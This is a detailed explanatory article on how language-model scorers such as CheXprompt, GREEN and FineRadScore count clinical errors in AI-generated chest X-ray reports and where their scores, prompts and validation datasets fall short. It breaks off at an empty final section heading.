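# Language-model scorers of clinical errors in generated radiology reports, and what they miss

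## Reports, references and the six kinds of error

In a radiology report, a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading medical images) tells the doctor who ordered an examination what the images show. Research groups and companies now build models that write these reports, mostly for chest X-rays. The usual motive is radiologists' workload, which *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* attributes to expanded screening, complex cases and staff shortages. Developers need to test these models on thousands of examinations, far more than radiologists have time to mark, so a program marks each generated report by comparing it with the one a radiologist wrote for the same images. Recent versions give both reports to a large language model, which counts or weighs the clinical errors.

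### What a report contains and what a generator writes

The American College of Radiology (ACR) suggests a format for radiology reports in its *Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025. The report starts with the patient's details and the relevant clinical information, followed by a body that describes the findings and compares them with any earlier examinations. An impression comes next, unless the report is brief.

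*How to Read Your Chest X-ray Report*, a guide for patients, gives a sample of each part. The indication, or reason for the examination, is a new persistent cough in a 64-year-old man with a history of lung cancer. The comparison section lists an X-ray from three years earlier. The findings cover the chest region by region: "Lungs are clear. No pneumothorax or pleural effusion." (A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall; a pleural effusion is fluid in the same place.) The impression states the conclusion and may recommend a next step, such as a CT scan for a new nodule in the left lung.

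Each observation in such a text is a finding, whether it is abnormal ("small left pleural effusion") or normal ("no pneumothorax"). Radiologists leave out many normal findings. According to the guide, if a radiologist doesn't mention a region, it usually means they looked and saw no problem there.

The model that writes the report is the generator, and different generators receive different inputs. For *ReXrank*, a public leaderboard for generators, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4V the images and a short instruction to write findings and an impression. Microsoft's MAIRA-2 also accepts the indication, the comparison section and the technique. One sample record on the leaderboard shows why that might help. A woman between 70 and 80 has nausea, vomiting and abdominal pain, and her doctor asks about free air, meaning air that has leaked out of the gut. A report that never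 mentions free air leaves the doctor's question unanswered, however accurate the rest of it is. The generator in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) receives even more. When an earlier X-ray exists, the prompt includes that image and the findings from its report, and asks for a thorough comparison.

Many generators write only the findings. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026), for instance, instructed Google's MedGemma-4B to produce only that section. *RadSEM* (2026), which presents its own scorer, argues for keeping the findings and impression separate because radiologists write the impression with the clinical context in mind, which makes it a poor standard for testing image reading.

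### Why the yardstick is a text

The radiologist's report is the reference report, and the generated one is the candidate report. The scorer is the whole procedure that turns the two into a score or an error count.

A program that could reliably check the candidate against the X-ray would need the same skill the generator is being tested on, and it would make reading errors of its own. Radiologists could do the checking, but *FineRadScore* (Huang, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) describes their annotations as a slow and expensive gold standard. Comparing the candidate with a reference report is much easier, and reference reports already exist. MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, holds 377,110 chest X-ray images from 227,835 studies, with the radiologists' reports.

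Some scorers do use the image. *RadSEM* notes that they have tended to rely on the images themselves, detectors for anatomical regions, and curated vocabularies of chest X-ray terms. *RadRef* (2026) works from the image without a reference report and reaches 73.1% agreement with radiologists' rankings, close to the leading scorers that use one. The same paper points out that a reference-based scorer can't be used until a radiologist has written a report, and that it has no access to evidence in the image that neither report mentions. If the radiologist overlooked a nodule and the generator caught it, the scorer will count the nodule as the generator's error.

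### Earlier metrics

Before language models were used as scorers, simpler metrics measured how closely a generated report resembled its reference. BLEU and ROUGE count the words and word sequences that two texts share. Huang and colleagues give the example of a candidate that reads "there is a focal lesion" and a reference that reads "there is no focal lesion". Four of the five words match, so BLEU-1, which counts only single words, gives 0.8 to a statement of the opposite. BERTScore compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each word in its context. It can therefore credit "no evidence of collapsed lung" as a paraphrase of "no pneumothorax seen", but the review *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* warns that it may also reward plausible statements that are wrong. CheXbert reduces a report to 14 fixed labels and ignores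 everything else. RadGraph extracts anatomical terms, observations and the relations between them, then measures the overlap; Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RadEval*, point out that the score can be no better than the extraction model. RadCliQ combines BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert and RadGraph to predict how many errors radiologists would count. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, object that its score is hard to interpret, and none of these metrics shows a developer which sentence was wrong or how much the error mattered. Harvard Medical School's *How Good Is That AI-Penned Radiology Report?*, which summarises a 2023 study of such metrics, reports that they failed to identify clinical errors reliably.

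### The six categories

That study relied on radiologists' error counts, which Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023) released in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*. The radiologists counted errors in six categories. Suppose the reference reads: "Small left pleural effusion, decreased since the earlier X-ray. No pneumothorax." These invented candidates would each contain one of the six errors.

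| Category | What the candidate does |
|---|---|
| False finding | Adds "right lower lobe pneumonia" |
| Omission | Never mentions the effusion |
| Wrong location | "Small right pleural effusion, decreased" |
| Wrong severity | "Large left pleural effusion, decreased" |
| Comparison absent from the reference | Adds "heart size unchanged since the earlier X-ray" |
| Omitted comparison | "Small left pleural effusion", with no word about the decrease |

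The six kinds of error are less distinct than the table suggests. If a report places a left effusion on the right, that could count as one wrong location or as two errors, a false finding on the right and an omission on the left. A difference in certainty, such as "effusion" in one report and "possible effusion" in the other, does not clearly fit any of the six.

The two comparison categories make sense given how generators learn. Real reports constantly refer to earlier examinations, and a generator picks up the habit whether or not it has an earlier image to refer to. Huang and colleagues describe invented references to earlier studies as a frequent fault and added a label for it, "invalid comparison". The sixth category is harsher because it counts a missing comparison as an error even when the generator never received the earlier X-ray and so could not know, for example, that an effusion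 had shrunk.

In each category, the radiologists counted clinically significant and clinically insignificant errors separately. The split follows RADPEER, the ACR's programme in which radiologists review one another's readings. A RADPEER reviewer who disagrees with a colleague's reading grades how excusable the miss was, then may add a letter for whether it is likely to be clinically significant. ReXVal uses only the judgement of significance, which seems right for a machine. Ostmeier and colleagues define a significant error as one with the potential to alter clinical decisions. A missed pneumothorax would usually qualify and a missed old, healed rib fracture usually would not, but much depends on the patient and on what the doctor had asked.

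Most of the language-model scorers reuse this scheme. In CheXprompt and GREEN, a language model, called the judge model, reads the two reports and sorts errors into the six categories. FineRadScore corrects the candidate line by line and labels its corrections with the same categories, sometimes giving one line several labels.

RaTEScore often appears alongside these scorers, as it does with GREEN and FineRadScore on the ReXrank leaderboard. But it uses small language models to pick out the medical terms in both reports and measures how well the terms match, rather than counting errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore leave it out of their list of LLM-based metrics, and Xu and colleagues group it with CheXbert and RadGraph.

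### ReXVal

Yu and colleagues drew 50 studies at random from the test portion of MIMIC-CXR and used the radiologist's report of each as the reference. They paired each reference with four candidate reports, making 200 pairs, and six board-certified radiologists reviewed every pair. The survey page showed the reference above its four candidates, which were in random order with their sources hidden. The radiologists counted errors in six categories at two levels of significance, so each entered twelve error counts per pair, and the six together entered 14,400. They worked from the reports alone, as a scorer does.

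The candidate reports, which the dataset's description calls "generated", are real reports about other patients rather than text a model wrote from an X-ray. For each reference, Yu and colleagues searched the training portion of MIMIC-CXR and retrieved the closest report according to each of four metrics: BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert and RadGraph. They chose close matches because a random report would have differed from the reference in so many ways that counting errors would make little sense, and because each metric's top pick shows which errors that metric misses. They acknowledge that the candidates are all fairly close to their references, so the dataset may not represent generated reports that stray further.

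Two more things limit what a good result on ReXVal shows. Its texts are impressions, a section that many generators do not write and that *RadSEM* describes as a poor test of image reading. Yu and colleagues also built RadCliQ from these 200 pairs, so RadCliQ's agreement with the six radiologists is partly agreement with its own training data.

Later datasets applied the same design to different reports. *Radiology Report Generation Models Evaluation Dataset For Chest X-rays (RadEvalX)* follows ReXVal, with two radiologists as annotators. Xu and colleagues start from the six categories for a newer set of 208 studies (148 findings sections and 60 impressions), with three candidates for each.

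### Kendall's tau

Most of these papers use Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to measure how well a scorer agrees with the radiologists. It ranges from -1 to 1 and depends only on how two raters order the same reports.

Take four candidates. The radiologists count 0 errors in A, 1 in B, 3 in C and 4 in D. A scorer, on a scale where 1 is best, gives A 0.9, B 0.5, C 0.6 and D 0.2. Four reports make six pairs, and for each pair one asks whether both raters prefer the same report. They agree that A beats B, C and D, and that B and C each beat D. That makes five agreements. On B against C they part ways, since the radiologists found fewer errors in B and the scorer put C ahead. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

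tau = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

Identical orders would give 1, exactly opposite orders -1, and unrelated orders something near 0.

Error counts are small whole numbers, so ties are common. Xu and colleagues use tau-b, a variant that adjusts for ties. It divides agreements minus disagreements by the square root of (N − T1) × (N − T2), where N is the number of pairs and T1 and T2 are the numbers of pairs tied by the first and second rater. If the radiologists had counted 2 errors in both B and C, the example would have five agreements, no disagreements and one tie, and tau-b would be 5 / √(5 × 6) = 0.91. It is below 1 because the scorer gave B and C different ranks, while the radiologists tied them.

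A good report has a high score and a low error count, so perfect agreement between the two gives a correlation of -1 unless researchers reverse the sign. Ostmeier and colleagues report positive values, but in Xu and colleagues' tables, a more negative value means better agreement.

Tau is also blind to size. A scorer that found exactly three errors too many in every report would get a perfect 1.

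The choice of pairs also matters. The 200 candidates in ReXVal form 19,900 pairs, but only 300 of those pairs share a reference. A tau over all the pairs therefore mostly reflects comparisons between reports about different patients. A developer who wants to know which of two generators did better on the same X-ray needs the 300 pairs that share a reference. Xu and colleagues calculate tau both ways on their own dataset, over all candidates together and within each study.

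## How CheXprompt and GREEN count errors

CheXprompt and GREEN both use a language model to count errors in six categories at two levels of significance, the same task Yu and colleagues gave their six radiologists. CheXprompt calls OpenAI's GPT-4 for every report it scores. GREEN uses a much smaller model trained on GPT-4's answers to the same task, and it turns the counts into a score between 0 and 1.

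### CheXprompt

Researchers at Microsoft, Stanford and other universities developed CheXprompt to evaluate reports from LLaVA-Rad, their 7-billion-parameter generator, in a way that came closer to a radiologist's judgement than older metrics did. Zambrano Chaves, Huang and colleagues (2024) called the scorer G-Rad in *Training Small Multimodal Models to Bridge Biomedical Competency Gap*. A later version of the same paper, *Towards a clinically accessible radiology multimodal model* (2024), uses the name CheXprompt. The preprint has also carried the title *Towards a clinically accessible radiology foundation model* (2024), and *Nature Communications* published the paper in 2025. The tables in the GREEN paper list CheXprompt under its original name, G-Rad.

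For each candidate, the program sends GPT-4 a prompt with the two reports and instructions to count the errors in each category, separating clinically significant errors from insignificant ones. Every prompt also includes the same five example pairs of reports, with the mean number of errors of each type. The candidate's total is the sum of the counts GPT-4 returns. A lower total is better, and there is no upper limit.

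GPT-4 isn't trained for this task, so the five examples are its only guide to how strictly it should count errors. The 2024 preprint describes the prompt but doesn't print it or give the source of the examples, although the code is public. The examples probably come from ReXVal, because mean counts imply several raters. If so, the prompt included the answers to five of the 200 pairs on which Zambrano Chaves and colleagues then tested GPT-4, which would make the result look slightly better than it should.

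An invented pair shows what the counts look like. The reference has seven findings:

- moderate left pleural effusion
- consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material instead of air) in the right lower lobe
- nodule in the left upper lobe
- mildly enlarged heart
- breathing tube in good position
- no pneumothorax
- old, healed rib fracture

The candidate report puts the consolidation in the left lung, omits the nodule and the rib fracture, and gets the other four findings right. A judge model should return one significant location error, one significant omission (the nodule), one insignificant omission (the fracture), and zero for the other nine counts. That makes two significant errors and three errors in total.

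Zambrano Chaves and colleagues ran the scorer with GPT-4 Turbo on the MIMIC-CXR test set. They calculated the average number of errors and the share of each generator's reports that had none, reasoning that a radiologist could use an error-free report with little or no editing. LLaVA-Rad did better than the other generators, but only 6.79% of its reports had no significant errors, and only 2.58% had no errors at all.

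That share is easy for hospital staff to understand, but it leaves out most of what GPT-4 counted, since a report with one significant error fails just as a report with nine does. A perfect report also fails if GPT-4 flags a single error that isn't there. The share depends heavily on the test set too. On two other collections, Zambrano Chaves and colleagues found up to 26% of LLaVA-Rad's reports free of errors.

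The references probably explain part of the low figure on MIMIC-CXR. LLaVA-Rad receives an X-ray and the reason for the examination, but no earlier X-ray, so it can't avoid omitting comparisons with earlier images. The researchers used GPT-4 to remove remarks about earlier examinations from much of its training text, but not from the test references.

Both versions of the preprint give 6.79% and 2.58%, but the later version describes a LLaVA-Rad trained on a third fewer image-report pairs and gives slightly different results on the older metrics. Its two percentages may have come from the earlier model.

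CheXprompt needs a strong judge model. When Zambrano Chaves and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model counted too many errors and agreed much less well with the radiologists. But strong commercial models have drawbacks. Ostmeier and colleagues point out that a hospital usually has to remove patients' identifying details and obtain ethical approval before it sends reports to an outside service. They also found that GPT-4 took up to 22 seconds to score each pair of reports. Xu and colleagues add that the output of such services can be inconsistent.

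### How GPT-4 trained GREEN

Ostmeier and colleagues wanted a scorer that a hospital could run on its own computers. They used distillation, training a small model to reproduce the answers that a larger one, GPT-4, gave for 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports from six public datasets.

The researchers made 20,000 pairs of reference and candidate reports in each of five ways. In the first set, they paired reports at random, so almost everything differed. In the second, they used BERTScore to pair each reference with the report closest to it in meaning. In the third, the candidate was the reference with some sentences removed and the rest shuffled, which produces omissions but no false findings. In the fourth, a generator wrote the candidates from X-ray images. In the fifth, the researchers used RadGraph's labels to alter the references, changing whether a finding was present or how large,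 severe or well placed it was.

Only the candidates from the generator are the kind of text that GREEN scores in practice. The others cover the range from nearly identical reports to unrelated ones. If the student model were trained only on generated reports, its training data might include few candidates with a single wrong word.

GPT-4 marked all 100,000 pairs. Ostmeier and colleagues compared GPT-4 with radiologists on ReXVal, but they report no check of these training answers by a radiologist. They could easily have checked GPT-4's counts on the RadGraph pairs, because they knew how many changes they had made to each report. The paper shows how those numbers were distributed, but not how often GPT-4's count matched them.

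The students were the open models LLaMA-2 and Mistral, with 7 billion parameters each, and Phi-2, with 2.7 billion. Ostmeier and colleagues first trained LLaMA-2 and Phi-2 further on radiology reports, hospital discharge summaries and medical abstracts, and called the results RadLLaMA-2 and RadPhi-2. They then trained each model to produce GPT-4's full answer from the same prompt. This took about 40 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model, split across eight GPUs.

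They chose RadLLaMA-2 as the GREEN model. It scores a pair in 3.75 seconds, or in about one second when it handles four together.

### What the GREEN model writes

The prompt contains the six categories, the two reports and a template for the answer. The model first writes a short explanation. It then lists the significant errors under the letters (a) to (f), with a count for each letter and a phrase for each error, and does the same for the insignificant errors. Finally, it gives the number of matched findings and lists them.

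Asking the model to list the errors before counting them probably improves its counts. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-RadJudge*, built a similar scorer from GPT-4 and the same six categories. When they asked GPT-4 to list every difference before counting, instead of asking for the counts directly, its counts came closer to the radiologists', with Kendall's tau rising from 0.69 to 0.73.

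GREEN's program extracts the numbers from the model's answer with regular expressions (text search patterns). This works only if the model follows the template, and even GPT-4 didn't always do so. In the sample answer that Ostmeier and colleagues print, the list of significant errors contains only category (c), wrong location, while the list of insignificant errors includes all six categories with a zero for each, so the program has to treat a missing category as a zero.

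The prompt lists false findings and omissions among the errors to count, but it also includes the instruction "Evaluate only the findings that appear in both reports." Both kinds of error involve a finding that appears in only one report, so following the instruction literally would exclude them. The model evidently does not follow it, since the paper's examples include errors of both kinds.

GREEN also summarizes errors across thousands of scored reports for developers. For each error category, it collects the phrases that describe significant errors and converts them into embeddings, so that phrases with similar meanings lie close together. It then groups the phrases into clusters and prints the one nearest the centre of the largest cluster. In the paper's example, the typical false finding is a small right pleural effusion. A developer who reads that might look for a reason in the training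 data, such as too many reports that mention one.

The summary shows the most common mistake in each category, which may not be the most serious. If a generator misses a pneumothorax once in 500 reports, the summary will show routine errors instead.

The same example also shows some loose sorting of errors. The typical error listed under comparisons absent from the reference is the candidate's mention of a discussion between doctors, which is invented but isn't a comparison with an earlier X-ray. This doesn't affect the GREEN score, because the score adds the six categories together, but a developer who relies on the breakdown might look for the wrong fault.

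### From counts to a score

The score uses two of the quantities in the answer:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

If there are no matched findings, the score is 0. The formula would give 0 in most such cases anyway, but the rule is needed when there are also no significant errors, because the formula would then divide zero by zero.

Ostmeier and colleagues illustrate the score with a reference report whose only finding is a pleural effusion. A candidate report with the same finding scores 1 because it has one match and no errors, while one stating that there is no effusion scores 0 because it has no matches and one significant error.

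The invented candidate from earlier has four matches, one significant omission and one significant location error, so its score is 4 / (4 + 2) = 0.67. The omitted rib fracture doesn't affect the score because it is an insignificant error. Ten more insignificant errors would leave the score at 0.67, and a candidate with at least one match and only insignificant errors scores a perfect 1.

The result therefore depends on how the judge model classifies each difference. The table shows the same candidate's scores under different classifications. The last column is the GREEN error count, which adds significant and insignificant errors and leaves out matches.

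| How the judge model reads the pair | Matches | Significant errors | Insignificant errors | GREEN score | GREEN error count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described above | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Missing rib fracture is significant | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.57 | 3 |
| Misplaced consolidation is a false finding plus an omission | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.57 | 4 |
| Misplaced consolidation is a location error and also a match | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 3 |

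The prompt never defines a match, so it allows all of these readings. In the printed sample, GPT-4 did not count a misplaced finding as a match, but it did count "No other notable findings". A sentence that describes no specific finding can therefore count as much as a correctly placed tumour.

A score of 0.5 means that the candidate has as many significant errors as matches, and 0.67 means two matches for every significant error. Each further error lowers the score by less. With four matches, the first significant error lowers it by 0.20, the second by 0.13 and the third by 0.10. Additional matches also reduce the effect of each error, which rewards adding safe statements.

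The GREEN score and the GREEN error count are easy to confuse, but they can rank two candidate reports in opposite orders. Suppose two candidates for the same reference each have four matches. The first has one significant error, which gives it a score of 0.80 and a count of 1. The second has three insignificant errors, which give it a score of 1 and a count of 3, so it ranks better than the first by score but worse by count.

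The two measures can also rank reports differently because of length. A long report with nine matches and three significant errors scores 0.75 on GREEN, while a short one with one match and one significant error scores 0.50, even though the short report has fewer errors.

Papers that quote GREEN's agreement with radiologists may be referring to either its score or its error count. On ReXVal, Ostmeier and colleagues report a tau of 0.63 for the score and 0.79 for the error count, both measured against the total number of errors the radiologists found. The error count estimates that total directly, whereas the score leaves out insignificant errors and includes matched findings, which the radiologists weren't asked to count.

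### What the student took from its teacher

Ostmeier and colleagues held back 10,000 of the pairs and compared each student's counts with GPT-4's. For significant errors, the mean absolute difference was 0.63 for RadPhi-2, which is the figure given in the paper's text, and 0.70 for RadLLaMA-2, the model that became GREEN. The pairs had an average of 3.1 significant errors each. RadLLaMA-2's count of matched findings differed from GPT-4's by 0.29 on average, and its GREEN score by 0.08.

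The extra medical training made a large difference. Without it, LLaMA-2's count of significant errors differed from GPT-4's by 1.35. RadPhi-2 matched GPT-4 best, but the researchers chose RadLLaMA-2 because it agreed more closely with the radiologists in ReXVal.

RadLLaMA-2 counted insignificant errors less accurately than a program that always answered zero would have. GPT-4 found an average of 0.15 of these errors per pair, so always answering zero would have been off by 0.15 on average, while RadLLaMA-2 was off by 0.20. Plain LLaMA-2 was also off by 0.15, so it may have been answering zero nearly every time.

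GPT-4 labeled about 95% of the errors it found as significant. This share is high partly because the random pairs match reports from different patients, where a difference such as a missing pneumonia is serious. But a student model trained on about twenty significant errors for every insignificant one has few examples from which to learn the distinction, which the GREEN score depends on.

GREEN can also learn GPT-4's regular mistakes, because its training rewards it for writing what GPT-4 wrote. The sample answer contains a likely example. The reference describes "faint infiltrates" (hazy patches in the lung) in the upper middle right field, and the candidate describes "subpleural infiltrates" in the upper dorsal right field. GPT-4 reported the change from "middle" to "dorsal" but missed the change from "faint", which describes severity, to "subpleural", which describes location. Ostmeier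 and colleagues seem to have missed it too, since they describe the pair as having exactly one changed modifier. If GPT-4 often stops after the first difference in a sentence, GREEN will have learned to do the same.

Occasional errors in a teacher model's answers harm a student model less than regular ones, because they follow no pattern the student could learn. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that a student can even improve on its teacher. The language models they tested, including GPT-4, tended to report more differences than radiologists did. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on GPT-4's answers to 10,197 pairs. The better one, which had already received extra training on biomedical text, agreed with the radiologists slightly more than GPT-4 did, and its errors were spread more evenly around their counts. Wang and colleagues credit the biomedical training, though they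 tested this on a single dataset.

GREEN, the student model, also adds errors of its own. On ReXVal, GPT-4's counts of significant location errors were about as close to the radiologists' average as individual radiologists' counts were, while GREEN's counts were further from it.

GREEN also does worse on reports unlike those it was trained on. Ostmeier and colleagues tested it on 15 pairs of abdominal CT reports. GPT-4 found an average of 9.19 significant errors per pair, and GREEN's counts differed from GPT-4's by 5.31 on average. Further training on 50,000 pairs from other kinds of scan reduced the difference to 3.12, still about a third of GPT-4's count. GPT-4 had inserted the errors into some of those 50,000 candidate reports and then marked them itself.

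### What GREEN leaves out

GREEN sorts errors into two levels of importance, and only the more important errors affect the score. A missed pneumothorax, which can kill a patient within hours, lowers the score as much as a missed nodule that needs a follow-up scan in three months. If two generators match the same number of findings, one that makes a dangerous error in each report will get the same score as one that makes a moderately important error in each report.

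GREEN's prompt also gives the judge model no information about the patient beyond the two reports, so GREEN can't take into account the patient's age, symptoms or the doctor's question unless one of the reports mentions them. An omission that leaves the doctor's question unanswered counts no more than any other significant omission. CheXprompt, as Zambrano Chaves and colleagues describe it, has the same limitation, even though LLaVA-Rad receives the reason for the examination.

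GREEN describes each error in a phrase of its own and doesn't record which sentence of the candidate or the reference the phrase refers to, so a developer has to find the sentence by hand. The program can't check the judge model's arithmetic either. A careful comparison would count every finding in the reference exactly once, as a match, an omission or an error of detail. GREEN's template doesn't require this, so a finding can appear twice in the answer or be left out, and the score will change without any sign that something went wrong.

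## How FineRadScore corrects a report line by line

Unlike GREEN, FineRadScore ties every error to a line of the candidate. Its judge model edits the candidate until its content matches the reference, and the program calculates a score from the edits. Huang and colleagues tested it with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as judge models.

### The editing task

The program splits the candidate report at full stops, except those next to a digit, and numbers the resulting lines. This exception keeps "2.2 cm" in one piece, but it also leaves a sentence that ends in a number joined to the next one.

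The judge model may delete a line, replace it with a corrected version, or insert a new one. It should make as few edits as possible, since otherwise it could delete the whole candidate and paste in the reference. But the prompt that Huang and colleagues print never mentions this limit. In it, they ask the model to correct only differences in meaning, and the model has to infer the rest from examples.

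Each edit comes with a short comment, one or more of the six error categories, and a severity label, which the program later converts to a number.

| Severity label | Number | An example from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent error | 4 | Tension pneumothorax, missed or wrongly reported |
| Urgent error | 3 | Missed pneumonia |
| Actionable nonurgent error | 2 | Lung nodule that needs follow-up |
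| Not actionable | 1 | Old rib fracture |

In a tension pneumothorax, trapped air builds up pressure in the chest and can quickly stop the circulation. The printed prompt omits the "invalid comparison" label and classifies invented comparisons as "not actionable", but they count as 1 in the score under either label.

The prompt is an edited version of the instructions that Huang and colleagues gave to radiologists. It has the model assume that every patient is in intensive care, so a slightly misplaced breathing tube counts as urgent. The model will also apply this assumption to a healthy person who came in with a cough.

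After the instructions, the prompt gives five worked examples. In one, the two reports describe the same normal chest in different words, and the right answer is an empty list. Some of the others contain mistakes. In the first example, the candidate mentions a partly collapsed area in the left lung that is absent from the reference, but the sample answer doesn't correct that line. It attaches a correction for "incorrect anatomy" to the line above, which only gives the reason for the X-ray. The second example has "[delete]" in the severity field and "Not actionable" in the correction field. It also calls a missed possible pneumonia urgent because of a fever that neither report mentions. Huang and colleagues found that the prompt with examples consistently did better than one without, so the examples evidently helped despite their mistakes.

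The model returns its edits in JSON, a text format in which every entry has a key. The key is the line number for a deletion or substitution, and "None" for an insertion. If the JSON is badly formed, the program prompts the model again, up to five times, which nearly always produced valid JSON.

Insertions share a key, and standard JSON software usually keeps only the last of several entries with the same key. Two insertions could therefore become one unless the code guards against it or the model puts both in a single entry. A candidate that omitted two findings would then look better than it should.

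### From edits to a score

A candidate that needs no edits scores 0. For other candidates, Huang and colleagues use the highest severity number in the report when they compare FineRadScore's severity ratings with a radiologist's, and the sum of the severity numbers when they compare FineRadScore with the error counts in ReXVal. Lower is better in both cases. The maximum can't exceed 4, while the sum has no upper limit.

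The invented candidate report from the discussion of CheXprompt and GREEN can illustrate line-by-line correction. It puts a consolidation in the left lung instead of the right and omits a nodule and an old rib fracture.

| Edit | Severity label | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute "right" for "left" in the line about the consolidation | Actionable nonurgent error | 2 |
| Insert the nodule | Actionable nonurgent error | 2 |
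| Insert the rib fracture | Not actionable | 1 |

The maximum is 2 and the sum is 5. A judge model could reasonably give the consolidation a 3, because the prompt lists a misplaced pleural effusion among the urgent errors, although one of the worked examples treats a misplaced consolidation as nonurgent.

Another candidate for the same reference gets six of the seven findings right but reports a tension pneumothorax where the reference has "no pneumothorax". Correcting this emergent error takes one substitution, so the maximum and the sum are both 4.

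There is a third way to combine the numbers. Jeong, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Image-Text Matching Improves Retrieval-based Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, had radiologists rate errors on the same scale, and they calculated both the maximum and an average per line of the original report. The average avoids penalising long reports. If each finding takes up one line, the three rules give these scores:

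| Rule | Misplaced consolidation and two omissions | False tension pneumothorax | Which candidate is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 2 | 4 | The one with the misplaced consolidation |
| Sum | 5 | 4 | The one with the false pneumothorax |
| Average per line | 1.00 | 0.57 | The one with the false pneumothorax |

GREEN also gives the higher score to the candidate with the false pneumothorax, 0.86 to 0.67. A doctor who believed that report might put a needle into the chest of a patient who had no trapped air, so the maximum seems to give the right answer here. But a report with ten urgent errors gets the same maximum as a report with one, and since the maximum has only five possible values, a large test set will have many ties.

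Another problem is that the sum treats the labels as amounts. Four missed rib fractures count as much as one missed tension pneumothorax, and nobody has shown that they should.

The score also depends on how the judge model arranges its edits. Huang and colleagues point out that a radiologist might insert "No focal consolidation", "No pleural effusion" and "No pneumothorax" as three lines, while the model puts all three into one sentence. If every inserted line is rated "not actionable", the same missing content adds 3 to the score in the first case and 1 in the second. GPT-4 also tended to rewrite a line where the radiologist had deleted it and inserted another, making one edit instead of two.

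### The ReFiSco datasets

Testing the edits requires reports that radiologists have already corrected. Two such datasets exist, ReFiSco-v0 and ReFiSco-v1, and both use chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR.

Tian, Hartung and colleagues (2023) describe the older one in *ReFiSco*. They chose 60 studies that had a single frontal X-ray and no mention of earlier examinations. For each study, they collected the radiologist's own impression and one each from X-REM and CXR-RePaiR, generators that search a collection of real reports for text that fits the image. Four radiologists each reviewed all 60 X-rays, seeing one randomly chosen impression per X-ray without being told its source. They corrected each impression line by line and rated the severity of every error.

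This produced 240 corrected impressions: 118 from X-REM, 69 from CXR-RePaiR and 53 from the original radiologists. Jeong and colleagues report that 18% of the X-REM impressions and 9% of the CXR-RePaiR impressions needed no correction. Only 34% of the radiologists' impressions needed none, and the reviewers found an urgent or emergent error in 36% of the radiologists' impressions. Some of these corrections probably reflect disagreement over wording or faint shadows, but the results show how much corrections depend on which radiologist makes them.

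Huang and colleagues made ReFiSco-v1 from another 100 studies. A generator called ClsGen wrote the findings from the X-rays, and GPT-4 summarised each set of findings as an impression, so the dataset covers both sections. One board-certified radiologist and one resident (a doctor training in the specialty) split the corrections. No report went to both, so nobody can measure how often they would have agreed. The 100 studies come from only 14 patients, which makes the dataset less varied than its size suggests.

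### Did the models choose the right edits?

Huang and colleagues applied each radiologist's corrections to the candidate report and used the corrected text as the reference. They gave the judge model both versions and checked whether it made the same kind of edit to each line as the radiologist had.

| What the radiologist did | GPT-4, v1 | Claude 3 Opus, v1 | GPT-4, v0 | Claude 3 Opus, v0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
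| Left the line unchanged | 94.85% | 90.86% | 91.18% | 73.38% |
| Deleted the line | 80.60% | 97.39% | 68.85% | 88.52% |
| Rewrote the line | 86.80% | 94.00% | 87.07% | 91.81% |
| Inserted at least one line in the report | 68.75% | 93.75% | 72.15% | 94.94% |
| Inserted nothing in the report | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Claude 3 Opus found more of the lines that needed correction than GPT-4 did, but it also edited more lines that didn't. GPT-4's figure for insertions is low partly because it tended to rewrite a line instead of deleting it and adding another. The insertion figures are also lenient. If a radiologist inserted three lines and the model inserted one, the model got full credit regardless of what its line said.

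These results look better than they are because the radiologists made the references by changing the generated reports as little as possible. Every line they left alone appears word for word in both texts, so an ordinary program for comparing text files would find all of those lines. It would also score 100% on the reports where the radiologist inserted nothing, since those references contain no extra lines to add. It is therefore a bad sign that Claude 3 Opus edited about 27% of the unchanged lines in ReFiSco-v0. It made no edits when the two reports were identical, so real errors elsewhere in a report seem to have led it to change good lines too.

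In normal use, the reference is a report that a radiologist wrote without seeing the candidate, and the two texts share much less wording. Jeong and colleagues compared X-REM and CXR-RePaiR with independently written impressions using BLEU-2, which counts shared words and word pairs, and got scores of 0.084 and 0.055. On the same metric, the uncorrected reports in ReFiSco-v0 score 0.40 against their edited versions. About a fifth of those reports are the radiologists' own, which probably raises the score, but not by enough to explain the gap.

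Huang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend a new dataset in which radiologists find the fewest edits that turn a generated report into the equivalent of the original MIMIC-CXR report. Their tests with shuffled references and paraphrased candidates only partly address the problem, because the references still began as edits of the candidates.

The percentages also date from 2024 and describe models that have since been replaced. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus on January 5, 2026, and developers now have to request access to it, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* (2026) set a shutdown date of October 23, 2026 for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo.

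A newer judge model doesn't necessarily make FineRadScore better. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) tested it with three more recent models on the chest X-ray findings that Xu and colleagues had collected. Its tau with the radiologists' error counts was 0.38 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.23 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.17 with GPT-4.1 mini. The choice of judge model can therefore matter more than the design of the scorer, and FineRadScore results from different judge models shouldn't go in the same table. Keeping the judge model fixed is hard, though, because companies often withdraw their models. For example, OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027.

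### What a radiologist can do with the edits

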